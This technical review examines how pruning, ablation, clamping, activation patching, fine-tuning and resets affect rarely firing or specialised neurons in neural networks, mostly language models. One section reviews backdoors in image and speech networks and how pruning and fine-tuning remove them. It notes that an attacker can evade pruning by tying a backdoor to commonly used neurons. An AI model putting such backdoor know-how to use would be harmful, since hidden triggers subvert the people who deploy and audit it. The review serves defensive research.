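Tests of rare facts in language models have given conflicting results. *ACE-Compression* (Ning, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with roughly 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, using SparseGPT to remove half of the weights in their main matrices. It compared scores on C-Eval, which tests broad academic knowledge, with scores on RoleEval, which tests knowledge of real people and fictional characters. In most cases, the models kept a smaller share of their original score on RoleEval than on C-Eval, and the difference was larger after pruning than after quantisation (storing the weights at lower precision).

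The researchers interpret this as greater harm to long-tail knowledge, the many facts that each come up rarely. But the two tests differ in subject, and possibly in difficulty, as well as in how common their facts are.

Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, made a closer comparison by dividing questions of similar kinds according to popularity. They tested three models with 8 billion or 9 billion parameters on PopQA, a set of about 14,000 factual questions, which they split into thirds by how many people viewed the subject's Wikipedia page. For each third, they calculated

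retention = accuracy after compression ÷ accuracy before compression

The models answered questions about popular subjects more accurately before compression and after most kinds of compression. But retention was higher for the least popular third than for the most popular third in 104 of 105 combinations of model and compression setting, which included quantisation as well as pruning. When pruning methods removed half of the individual weights, retention for the least popular third was 16.5 to 28.4 percentage points above overall retention.

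The pattern was weaker on a second set of questions, Head-to-Tail, where the least popular group had higher retention than the most popular in 82 of 105 combinations. The researchers also counted how many questions a model answered correctly before compression but incorrectly afterwards. On Head-to-Tail, this loss was greater for popular subjects in only 48 of the 105 combinations.

Lucky guesses may account for part of the PopQA result. A model that knows nothing about an obscure athlete may still guess the right sport, and pruning need not destroy its ability to guess. Suppose guessing supplies 10 percentage points of accuracy for every group, and pruning erases half of the remaining correct answers:

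| Popularity | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 45% | 27.5% | 61% |
| Medium | 15% | 12.5% | 83% |
| Low | 15% | 12.5% | 83% |
| All questions | 25% | 17.5% | 70% |

Retention in the least popular third is 13 points above the overall figure, although pruning erased the same share of real knowledge in every group. The amount of guessing is an assumption, but the example shows that higher retention doesn't necessarily mean rare facts are more robust.

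Even if models couldn't guess the answers, these tests would not establish what happens to rare features. A question about an obscure person may depend mostly on common features, such as those for names and occupations. The tests also can't detect the loss of facts that the original model didn't know.

### Neurons that a task depends on

In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, Siam and colleagues removed specialised neurons directly from four versions of Qwen2.5 that its developers had trained for mathematics or programming. The models had 1.5 billion or 7 billion parameters. Siam and colleagues ranked the neurons in each feed-forward layer by their specificity to the model's task, using the activity comparison described earlier. The comparison prompts were everyday dialogue and questions about a passage.

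When the researchers removed the neurons most specific to the task, the models were close to failing at it after losing about 5% of their neurons, and accuracy fell to almost zero at about 10%. Removing the least specific neurons reduced accuracy much more gradually (see the accuracy figures below). The researchers then retrained the models on examples of the task.

| Model | Unpruned | 10% of neurons removed | 20% removed | 35% removed | 35% removed, then retrained |
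|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 94.5% | 92.2% | 85.7% | 57.9% | 73.8% |
| Mathematics, 1.5B | 84.0% | 82.1% | 68.9% | 22.4% | 51.3% |
| Programming, 7B | 85.4% | 79.3% | 65.9% | 43.3% | 68.3% |
| Programming, 1.5B | 62.8% | 45.1% | 32.9% | 6.7% | 31.1% |

The recovery figures come from models that had lost their least specific neurons. They don't show whether the same retraining would restore performance on a task if a model had lost the neurons most specific to that task.

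Damage to some general function, such as producing coherent text, could also cause a collapse, but the results for dialogue and passage questions make this less likely. Removing the neurons most specific to mathematics or programming changed the models' answers to those prompts relatively little, while removing the least specific neurons changed them most. However, the comparison measured similarity in meaning to the unpruned model's answers, not correctness.

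Pruning can also cause damage that accuracy doesn't measure. After losing 30% of its neurons, the larger mathematics model still solved 68.7% of the problems, but 99.7% of its outputs ended in a loop of repeated text, often after a correct answer. Retraining reduced that share to 22.8%.

These neurons are specialised, but they may still activate often. A neuron that responds to numbers could be active throughout a mathematics problem and almost inactive in a conversation.

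### How a feature can survive while an answer is lost

The two bodies of evidence are compatible, because a feature's direction can survive pruning even if the behaviour that depends on it is lost. A feature helps the model answer a question only if the right input still activates it strongly enough and later layers still use it. Comparing decoder directions by cosine similarity tests neither condition.

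Suppose a rare feature gives the correct next token a score of 4, while the only other likely token scores 3. When the model converts these scores into probabilities, the correct token gets 73% and the other gets 27%. If pruning halves the feature's activation, the correct token's score falls to 2 and the wrong token becomes the more likely one, at 73%. This happens even though the feature's direction is unchanged, so its cosine similarity with the original is still 1.

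*When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (Gupte, Zhang and Khalili, 2026) shows a similar gap between representation and use. Gupte and colleagues applied the same SAE to a model before and after pruning, which avoided the problem of random seeds. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) had earlier found that SAEs trained on an original model still work on the compressed one, with slightly lower performance. Gupte and colleagues also tested whether removing particular features still had the intended effect.

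One test used a classifier that had learned to rely on gender when predicting a person's profession. The researchers removed gender-related features and measured how much this reduced that reliance. In a second test, they checked whether removing the features for one class made that class harder to detect without affecting the others. The table gives average scores for the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B after 50% pruning, where higher is better.

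| | Unpruned | Magnitude | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions preserved by the SAE's reconstruction | 0.989 | 0.964 | 0.989 |
| Removal of reliance on gender and similar cues | 0.305 | 0.130 | 0.240 |
| Effect limited to the intended class | 0.042 | 0.009 | 0.030 |

After magnitude pruning, the reconstruction score fell by less than 3%, but the other two scores fell by 57% and 79%. In a more extreme case from Borobia and colleagues' results, a publicly available SAE trained on the original Gemma 3 reconstructed all but 2.4% of the variance in the activations of the version pruned by 50% with Wanda, even though that version could barely predict text.

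Gupte and colleagues did not report results by firing rate, but their theory suggests why rare features might be vulnerable. They show that the damage to an SAE's reconstruction depends on the average squared change that pruning makes to a layer's output:

average squared change = Σ λᵢ × ‖ΔW vᵢ‖²

ΔW is the change in the layer's weights. The vectors vᵢ are perpendicular directions in the layer's input, and λᵢ is the average squared size of the input along each one. Suppose one direction has a value of 1 on half of all tokens, so its λ is 0.5. Another has a value of 4 on 1 token in 10,000, so its λ is 16/10,000 = 0.0016. If the layer's weights respond equally strongly to both, erasing the response to the rare direction adds about 1/300 as much to the average squared error as erasing the response to the common one. But on the tokens where the rare direction occurs, the squared error is 16 times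 as large as the error from erasing the common direction on the tokens where that one occurs. A pruning method can therefore preserve the layer's output well on average while destroying its response to a rare feature.

A pruned model may also still recognise some answers that it can no longer produce. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) used Wanda to remove half the weights of Qwen3-8B, then asked it questions in nine languages. Accuracy fell by 1.1 percentage points in English and by 21.3 in Swahili. They then looked at questions that the original model had answered correctly both in its own words and when choosing from four options. After pruning, the model could answer 39% of these questions in Swahili only when it saw the options, compared with 12% in English and 50% in Bengali.

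In such cases, the first token of the correct answer typically fell from first to third or fourth among the model's predictions. On a smaller set of questions, the model answered 46.9% correctly before pruning and 37.8% afterwards when it always chose the most probable token. When the researchers sampled ten answers to each question, at least one was correct for 57.0% of the questions before pruning and 56.3% afterwards. Pruning had mostly lowered the ranking of correct answers that the model could still produce.

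This may help explain why tests of factual knowledge give different results for pruned models. *UniComp* (2026) reports that scores on broad knowledge benchmarks, such as the multiple-choice test MMLU, stay fairly stable under compression. *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark, LLM-KICK, in which models lost much of their ability on knowledge-intensive tasks after only 25% to 30% pruning, although their perplexity hardly rose. A multiple-choice test can miss this loss because it supplies the answer as an option.

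How often the pruned model could still produce a correct answer varied widely between languages. Among questions where its preferred answer was wrong, ten random attempts included a correct answer for 59% in Swahili but only 12% in Bengali and Telugu. Wen and colleagues suggest that more of the knowledge may actually have been lost in those two languages, although the original model also couldn't answer some of these questions.

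## Switching neurons off and forcing them on

Researchers who want to find out what a neuron does, or to change a model's behaviour without retraining it, usually intervene while the model is running, instead of pruning the neuron. They switch it off by ablating it, or force it on by clamping its activation at a chosen value. Either way, the immediate result is

change in the residual stream = (new activation − old activation) × v

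where v holds the neuron's outgoing weights. Later layers then respond to the change and may amplify it, ignore it or cancel it.

### Why weak connection makes clamping hard

Suppose a researcher wants to raise one output by 2, using one of the three example neurons from earlier sections.

| Neuron | Outgoing weight | Usual activation when firing | Change needed | Change as a multiple of usual activation |
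|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.01 | 1 | 200 | 200 |

The last column gives the fairest comparison, because rescaling doesn't affect it. The rescaling described earlier, which gives C the same outgoing weight as B, would reduce the change needed to 1, but a change of 1 would still be 200 times C's usual activation.

A program can easily set C to 200, and the large number does no harm by itself, since the next step only multiplies it by the outgoing weights. But a real neuron has many outgoing weights, and clamping it to a large value magnifies its effect through all of them. Suppose B and C each have a second outgoing weight of 0.006, left over from the random start of training. Raising B's activation by 1 moves the second output by only 0.006, while raising C's by 200 moves it by 1.2, more than half of the intended effect.

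Researchers rarely go that far. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) multiplied activations by factors between 0 and 3, which would raise C's contribution from 0.01 to at most 0.03. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) mentions experiments that multiplied features by up to 15, which would raise C's contribution to 0.15. Multiplication can't activate a ReLU neuron whose output is zero, because any multiple of zero is zero. To force on a neuron that rarely fires, a researcher has to add to its activation or replace that activation with another value.

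### What counts as off

In *Language Arithmetics*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) tried to control which language a model writes in. They measured how often each neuron fired on text in 21 languages and selected neurons that fired mostly on one or two of them. They also required each neuron to fire often on at least one language, so these neurons are specialised but not rarely active.

In one experiment, the researchers asked 70 questions in English while switching off the neurons for one widely used language after another. Setting the neurons to 0 was not enough. The researchers had to use −1 in Llama-3.1-8B and −2.5 in Mistral-Nemo, where values from 0 to −2 had failed. With its English neurons set to −1, Llama switched to Spanish, French and occasionally Russian, though some answers stayed in English.

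Setting a normally positive activation to a negative value reverses the neuron's contribution, while setting it to 0 only removes it. If the activation is normally 0.8, setting it to 0 removes 0.8v from the residual stream, and setting it to −1 removes 1.8v. If the researchers replaced the gate term of each SwiGLU neuron, −1 is also outside the term's normal range, because SiLU never falls below about −0.28.

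So although setting the neurons to 0 failed, this doesn't show that −1 is their natural resting value. Other neurons may also lead the model to write English, and removing one group's contribution may have been too little to outweigh them. Even at its loosest setting, the method selected only 151 English neurons in Llama, compared with 1,965 for German and 5,687 for Tibetan.

Setting neurons to 0 did help in a second experiment, in which Llama had to answer simple questions in a different language from the one they were asked in. The researchers increased each target-language neuron's activation by its average on text in that language. With the largest set of neurons, the model answered in the target language 43.3% of the time, and setting the input language's neurons to 0 as well raised this to 55.4%. When the researchers replaced the activations with the averages instead of adding them,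 the figures were only 32.8% and 42.8% respectively. Gurgurov and colleagues think addition works better because it preserves more of the information already in the activations.

Languages that were probably scarce in the training data were harder to force. The researchers suggest that the model represents these languages more weakly or less distinctly. A shortage of selected neurons seems an unlikely reason, since many were selected for Tibetan.

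For some neurons, 0 is a poor off value because their activations are rarely near 0. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on most inputs and 5 when its feature is present. Setting it to 0 changes the residual stream on every input, whereas setting it to 3 changes the residual stream only when the feature is present. The mean can also be a poor off value, since a neuron that is at −2 half the time and at 2 the other half has a mean of 0, a value it never takes.

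Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, compared several off values, including a neuron's most common activation, which they call its peak. They reason that ablation does two kinds of damage. It removes the information that the neuron carried, and it adds noise that grows with the distance from the neuron's default value. The researchers studied units in attention blocks, most of which have activations centred on zero. When they switched off a random half of these units in Mistral 7B, its accuracy at predicting the next token fell as follows:

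| Replacement value | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 60.1% |
| Peak | 51.3% |
| Mean | 49.7% |
| Zero | 48.0% |
| Activations from random or machine-generated text | 17.9% to 27.0% |

In an image model, setting neurons to their most common activation, their mean activation or zero gave no significant differences. The choice should also matter little for a rarely firing ReLU neuron. Neuron B's most common activation is 0 and its mean is 0.0004, so all three methods set it to almost the same value.

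### Neurons with substitutes

An intervention can also fail because other neurons carry the same information. The "H-neurons" that Gao and colleagues reported in December 2025 show how easily researchers can overlook these substitutes. The H stands for hallucination, when a model produces plausible but false statements.

The researchers sampled ten answers to each of many trivia questions, then kept 1,000 questions that a model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. They measured each neuron's contribution as

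|activation| × ‖v‖ ÷ ‖output of the whole layer‖

and trained a classifier to predict from these contributions whether an answer was false. An L1 penalty pushed most of the classifier's weights to zero. The neurons that kept positive weights, between 1 in 100,000 and 35 in 100,000 depending on the model, were the H-neurons. In Gemma-3-27B, a classifier that used them judged 83.6% of trivia answers correctly, compared with 65.2% for one that used the same number of random neurons.

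Multiplying the H-neurons' activations by larger factors generally made models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading text, give in to mistaken objections and obey harmful instructions. In Gemma-3-4B, however, the tendency to give in to objections first rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues suggest that strong amplification may push a model's internal state outside its normal range, and they conclude that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons is not enough for effective control.

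A known weakness of an L1 penalty is that it selects arbitrarily between neurons that duplicate one another. Suppose two neurons always make the same contribution, and the classifier needs a combined weight of 1 on them. The L1 penalty is 1 however the weight is divided, so which neuron appears important depends on small accidents in the data. An L2 penalty, which adds up the squared weights, is 1 if one neuron has all the weight but 0.5 if they share it equally, so it keeps both.

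If the second neuron has the same pattern of activity but contributes a tenth as much, the classifier would need ten times the weight to use it, so an L1 penalty favours the first. This method is therefore unlikely to select weakly connected neurons unless researchers put all contributions on a common scale.

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (September 2026) retested the claim on Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of that model. Detection worked again, but the selected neurons were far from unique. Across three sets of questions, 19 of the 22 neurons selected in Gemma correlated, positively or negatively, at above 0.7 with at least one unselected neuron. Repeating the selection on resampled data gave sets that overlapped only moderately. Selecting the same number of top-ranked neurons with an L2 penalty recovered at most a quarter of the original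 selection.

A classifier trained on one set of questions also worked on the others, even where separately selected sets of neurons did not overlap. Many different sets of neurons evidently carry similar information about false answers.

The interventions had small effects. On trivia questions, switching off the selected neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%. Cavus and colleagues conclude that these neurons have a causal effect beyond that of random ones. But their significance test compared suppression with no intervention, and switching off random neurons from the same layers also lowered accuracy, to 48.2%. More than half of the fall may therefore not depend on which neurons were selected. Doubling the selected neurons' activations also lowered accuracy slightly, to 49.0%, which looks more like a general disturbance than control over truthfulness. The retest did not measure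 compliance, so it leaves the original claim about compliance open.

Any one of a group of correlated neurons can be used to detect the same feature, but the neurons may have different outgoing weights and therefore different effects. To find out whether they also make up for one another's loss, researchers would have to switch off whole groups, as Shilov and colleagues did with the six neurons for words that follow "an". Cavus and colleagues leave a test based on correlated groups for future work.

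### Self-repair

Even a neuron with no duplicate may appear unimportant if later parts of the model compensate for its removal. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which could have explained the compensation because it trains models to work with parts missing.

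Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single attention heads. A head's direct effect is the amount that its own output adds to the score of the correct next token. They define

self-repair = change in the token's score − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the score. If removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, and an ablation test would measure less than half of the head's direct effect.

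Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original effect, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

Part of it comes from the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a number S that grows with the stream's length. Removing a head tends to shorten the stream, so the divisor falls to a smaller value, S′, and everything that remains grows. The score changes by

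(S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

If the original score is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the change is 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. The 2% change in the divisor offsets 38% of the head's direct effect, even though no other component has responded. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that normalisation typically offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect. In one head they examined closely, setting the output to zero shortened the stream on every token tested, while replacing it with the head's output on unrelated text did so on 91%. They therefore advise researchers to avoid zero ablation or to hold the divisor fixed.

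This seems to conflict with Pochinkov and colleagues' finding that substituted activations did by far the most damage. But they took their substitutes from random characters, random tokens and machine-generated text, whereas Rushing and Nanda used ordinary text from the models' training data.

Specialised neurons cause some of the remaining self-repair. Suppose an early component adds x to a token's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the early component also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by 0.3x instead of x. In Llama-7B, a single one of the last layer's 11,008 neurons often made up for at least 10% of a removed head's direct effect. Different neurons did this on different text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most on more than 16% of the tokens studied.

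The same subtraction would make it harder to force a neuron on. If later neurons cancel 70% of whatever B or C adds, raising the final output by 2 requires an initial contribution of 6.7. B's activation would have to rise by 3.3, which is still within its normal range, while C's would have to rise by 667.

Models may also self-repair because several components can perform the same task. In a sentence such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave the keys to", some attention heads copy the name "Mary" to the end. When researchers remove these heads, later heads copy it instead. Rushing and Nanda suggest that each layer may correct the remaining error in a draft prediction it receives as input. They consider this speculative, partly because some basic types of head don't seem to have backups.

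### Telling weak connection from sharing and duplication

Weak connection, duplication and sharing can all make a single neuron look unimportant. Suppose a model gives a certain answer whenever an output exceeds 5, and compare three ways in which neurons might contribute to that output:

| Arrangement | Normal output | One neuron removed | All removed | One forced on alone at its usual activation |
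|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two duplicates contributing 8 each | 16 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 100 neurons contributing 0.08 each | 8 | 7.92 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Neuron C alone, contributing 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

When neurons are duplicates, removing one doesn't change the answer, but forcing one on is enough to produce it. An answer that is hard to change by ablation (removing neurons) can therefore still be easy to produce by clamping (forcing them on). When 100 neurons share the feature, removing one doesn't change the answer and forcing one on doesn't produce it, as with C. Only removing the whole group shows that the model depends on them.

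A neuron that helps represent many features can contribute little to this one but still have large outgoing weights and contribute a lot to its layer's output, unlike C, which contributes little to anything. Clamping such a neuron hard enough to produce the answer would also disturb the other features.

The difficulties that researchers have reported so far are weak evidence about the effect of weak connections. Gao and colleagues' selection method favours neurons that contribute a lot. Gurgurov and colleagues' method ignores outgoing weights, so it may have selected some weakly connected neurons, but the researchers did not report which ones. None of these studies first identified weakly connected neurons and then tried to force them on.

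### When an intervention works for the wrong reason

A successful intervention can be misleading too. In activation patching, researchers run a model on one input, save some of its activations and insert them while the model processes a second input. If the output changes to match the first input, they conclude that the activations carried the relevant information. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that this conclusion can be wrong when researchers patch a direction across several neurons.

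Their simplest example is a network whose output equals its input. A main path does all the work, and two other neurons, here called P and Q, contribute nothing. P's activation equals the input, but its outgoing weight is 0. Q has an outgoing weight of 2, but its activation is 0 on every input. Now suppose a researcher runs the network on the input 1 and patches in activations from the input 5:

| What the researcher patches | P | Q | Output |
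|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| P | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Q | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both neurons completely | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Only the direction P + Q | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Patching the direction P + Q replaces the sum of the two activations but keeps their difference. The sum becomes 5 and the difference stays at 1, so P becomes 3 and Q becomes 2. Q then adds 2 × 2 = 4 to the main path's 1, and the output is 5. The output changes because the patch uses differences in P, which can't affect the output, to activate Q, which is normally silent. This result can be mistaken for evidence that the network stores its input in the direction P + Q.

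Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. The task was to complete sentences like the one about Mary and John, and the patch was meant to make the model choose the wrong name. Earlier research had found that attention heads pass on the position of the right name and that the feed-forward block in layer 8 contributes little. The researchers nevertheless trained a direction in that block's hidden neurons to switch the model's answer, and another in the residual stream just after the block, which carries the position signal. The table shows how far each patch reduced the gap between the scores of the two names. A reduction above 100% means that the wrong name scores higher on average.

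| What the researchers patched | Reduction in the gap | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the hidden neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part in the null space of the outgoing weights | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All the hidden neurons | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the relevant later heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
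| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

For the hidden neurons, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that has no effect by itself, and patching all the neurons slightly favoured the right answer. The direction in the residual stream had neither problem. Such misleading directions are probably common, because a layer with 3,072 hidden neurons and 768 outputs has at least 2,304 hidden dimensions that have no effect on its output.

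### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) accept that such directions are common but reject the term "illusion". In their view, the directions reflect how networks actually spread information over many neurons. Several of these researchers had developed the method Makelov and colleagues used to find the directions.

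Wu and colleagues' main technical objection is that the null-space check can reject a correct answer. In the simple network, the main path is a third neuron, R, whose activation equals the input and whose outgoing weight is 1. Patching R from 1 to 5 correctly gives an output of 5. Removing the null-space part of R's direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2) across P, Q and R. They calculate that patching along this remainder raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, which is 20% of the original increase.

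That result depends on leaving the remainder shorter than length 1. If it is rescaled to length 1, as in Makelov and colleagues' code, the output is 5 and R passes the check. According to a footnote in the reply, rescaling would increase the discrepancy, but the arithmetic shows that it reduces it. With rescaling, however, the misleading direction P + Q also passes, because the network has a single output and only one direction can affect it. Without rescaling, both directions fail. The simple network therefore can't show whether the check works in GPT-2, where the layer has 768 outputs.

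The reply's criticism of the measurements is more persuasive. The patch reduced the gap by 46.7% but switched only 4.2% of answers. A patch that lowered the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25% would reduce the gap by about 50% without changing the prediction. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a task, so a component that closes half of the gap still matters.

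Wu and colleagues also object to a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. They argue that a direction trained and tested on the same pair may produce the desired answer without showing how the model recalls facts in general.

The two groups agree about most of the evidence from GPT-2. In Wu and colleagues' search, patching in the residual stream switched about 70% of answers, and patching in the hidden neurons switched 4%. Wu and colleagues interpret the 4% as a failure to find anything, whereas Makelov and colleagues attribute the partial effect to a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

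### Waking a neuron that looks dead

Grant and colleagues show that a similar problem can arise without any search for a direction. A common way to steer a model is to add the difference between its average activations on two kinds of input. In their example, a ReLU neuron receives four numbers and computes

ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

Inputs of class A produce (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and inputs of class B produce (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). The neuron's activation is 0 in all four cases, so it counts as dead by any test on ordinary data. The average for class A minus the average for class B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this difference to the first class B vector gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which raises the neuron's activation to 0.5.

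The network's other two neurons, which normally detect class A, both stay at zero on the altered input. The network now classifies this input as A entirely because of a neuron that plays no part in recognising real examples of A. The researchers also extend the network so that the same change looks harmless in some contexts but produces a third, unintended class in others.

Unnatural combinations are hard to avoid, even when each value is normal on its own. If a model's natural states fill a circle of radius 1, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both possible, but taking the first number from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. Grant and colleagues found that three widely used methods, including reconstruction with an SAE, moved real language models away from their natural states. Penalising this movement while training a patching method reduced it without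 lowering the method's accuracy, but doesn't guarantee that silent neurons stay inactive.

A neuron that never activates on ordinary text may still affect a steering experiment. Pruning it would not change the model's outputs on that text, but it could change the effect of a steering vector.

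## Changing neurons by further training

Developers who want a lasting change in a model's behaviour usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning has little direct effect on a neuron that none of those examples activates. A silent ReLU neuron receives no gradient, and with GELU or SiLU the gradient is usually small. If example neuron B fires only at one rare surname and a developer fine-tunes the model on text without that surname, B's weights barely change, and B still contributes about 8 the next time the surname appears.

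Weight decay acts on silent neurons, but it usually changes them only slightly during fine-tuning, because learning rates are low and there are few steps. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, used a learning rate of 0.00002 and a decay strength of 0.01. At those settings, even 10,000 steps of AdamW would shrink a silent neuron's weights by only about 0.2%.

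The network's behaviour can change even if B's weights do not, because fine-tuning also alters other neurons. Changes in earlier layers may stop the surname from activating B, and changes in later layers may alter B's effect. A rare behaviour can therefore survive training that never elicits it, but it won't always.

### Evidence from backdoors

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker trains into a network to appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. Backdoors are useful for testing this argument because researchers who plant one know exactly what triggers it. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) reproduced three backdoors. Sunglasses made a face recogniser identify any wearer as one chosen person, a noise pattern made a speech recogniser output the wrong digit, and a sticky note made a traffic-sign detector misclassify signs.

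In the face recogniser's last convolutional layer, some neurons were almost inactive on ordinary photographs but active when the sunglasses appeared. Fine-tuning on ordinary photographs gives such neurons almost no gradient. The researchers found that fine-tuning provided some protection against backdoors but was not enough by itself.

They therefore tried removing the neurons instead. They ran each network on clean inputs, pruned the neurons in its last convolutional layer starting with the least active, and stopped once accuracy on clean inputs had fallen by more than 4%. The backdoor's success rate fell from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. The first neurons they pruned were inactive on all inputs, so removing them changed nothing. The backdoor stopped working only after they had pruned 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons.

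An attacker can evade pruning by making the backdoor depend on neurons that ordinary inputs also use, but fine-tuning on clean data does change those neurons. Fine-pruning combines the two methods by pruning first and then fine-tuning. In some cases it reduced the backdoor's success rate to 0% while lowering accuracy on clean inputs by only 0.4%.

The pruning step can't distinguish a backdoor neuron from one that detects a rare but legitimate input, since both are inactive on the clean data. If that data contains no examples of the rare input, the accuracy check won't detect the damage from removing the legitimate neuron either.

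### Dormancy in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, neurons can become inactive when training continues for a long time and its targets keep changing. Sokar and colleagues mainly studied DQN, a program that learns to play Atari video games by estimating the future reward from each action. Its training targets change as it learns because they depend partly on its own earlier estimates. The share of its neurons that output zero on every sampled input rose steadily during training.

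To look for the cause, the researchers trained an image classifier on 10,000 photographs. The number of dormant neurons fell when the labels stayed fixed, but rose when the researchers shuffled the labels every 20 passes through the data, with a jump at each shuffle. Dormant neurons also accumulated in agents that learned from a fixed set of recorded games, but not when the targets were fixed too. Changing targets therefore seem to contribute more to dormancy than changing inputs.

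Missing gradients only partly explain dormancy. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative sums by a small number instead of setting them to zero, so it always has a gradient, but using it reduced dormancy only slightly.

Sokar and colleagues' remedy, ReDo, does the following every 1,000 steps in the Atari experiments:

1. It calculates each neuron's dormancy score on a sample of 64 game states.
2. It gives every neuron at or below the threshold new random incoming weights.
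3. It sets those neurons' outgoing weights to zero.

A reset neuron adds nothing at first because its outgoing weights are zero. If the old neuron was silent on an input, the reset doesn't change the network's output on that input. The new neuron can still learn, because its outgoing weights receive a gradient whenever it fires. If its activation is 1 and the gradient at the output is −0.2, a step of ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 raises the outgoing weight from 0 to 0.02. The incoming weights then receive a gradient too. Giving reset neurons random outgoing weights led to lower scores, which the researchers attribute to the immediate change in the network's output.

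ReDo helped most when agents made many training updates for each step of play, which normally increases dormancy and lowers scores. On 17 Atari games, with four times the usual number of updates per step, agents with ReDo outscored agents with weight decay and agents whose last layer was periodically reset. The ReDo agents performed about as well after 2.5 million frames of play as agents with the usual number of updates did after 10 million.

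ReDo's benefit was less clear on simulated robot tasks. It did not improve agents with networks of the standard size, perhaps because these networks had more neurons than the tasks required. In a task with a four-legged robot, agents with layers half as wide earned an average total reward of 4,472 with ReDo and 3,964 without it. With layers a quarter as wide, the averages were 2,115 and 2,016. Both differences were smaller than the reported spread between runs.

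Most of the dormant neurons were evidently dispensable, since removing them during training did not affect the agents' scores. Resetting the same number of random neurons, or of the most active ones, made performance collapse. But average scores could hide losses that matter only in rare states, and 64 states are a small sample for judging whether a neuron is dormant. A neuron that fires on 1 state in 1,000 has a 94% chance of being inactive on all 64, so ReDo could erase a useful rare feature.

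*Calibrated Partial Resets* (2026) reports a similar rise in dormancy over much longer training. The share of dormant neurons under Adam rose throughout 400 million steps, and rose faster after the first 200 to 300 million, when performance also declined. The share stayed almost flat with two reset methods that use running averages of each neuron's usefulness. A running average is also more likely than a single small sample to capture the usefulness of a neuron that rarely fires.

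### Gradients as a test for idle neurons

A neuron with a low average activation may still be learning, so several newer methods use gradients to decide which neurons to reset. Liu and colleagues followed 1,000 neurons with low gradient-based scores through the rest of training, and none recovered on its own. In networks that add each block's output to its input, gradient-based resets improved performance on four difficult movement tasks, while ReDo performed poorly. Pruning neurons with low gradient scores also did less damage than pruning those with low activations.

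The two scores should agree more closely in simple ReLU networks. Liu and colleagues prove that if a ReLU neuron is silent on every sampled input, the gradient for its incoming weights is also zero. But the formula for their score uses the gradient with respect to the neuron's output, which can be large for a silent neuron with strong outgoing weights.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2026), in *PRIME*, measured how often low activations and low gradients occur together. They used small networks, with 32 neurons per hidden layer, to control three simulated drones that provided phone coverage after a disaster. In one layer, about 45% of neurons had low activations but only about 17% had low gradients, so at least 62% of the neurons with low activations must have had gradients above the threshold.

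The thresholds probably exaggerate this gap. A neuron counted as dormant if its activation was below half of the layer's average, but its gradient counted as low only if it was below 8% of the average. Some neurons would fall between these limits even if activations and gradients were perfectly correlated.

Qiu and colleagues reset only neurons with both low activations and low gradients, a condition that *Silent Neuron Theory and Plasticity Preservation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) had introduced. This raised their measure of typical reward by 24.9% compared with no resets. It also reduced the share of dormant neurons from 40–45% to 10–20%.

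Even this double test can misidentify a useful rare neuron. A neuron like B, which fires rarely but has large outgoing weights, can receive a strong gradient while the network's predictions on its feature are still poor. Once they are good, the gradient of the loss approaches zero. B's average activation is also low, so the test would then mark it as idle even though it has finished learning. *Silent Neuron Theory* reduces this problem by using the gradient of the network's output instead of the loss, but that gradient is also zero if the sample doesn't contain B's feature.

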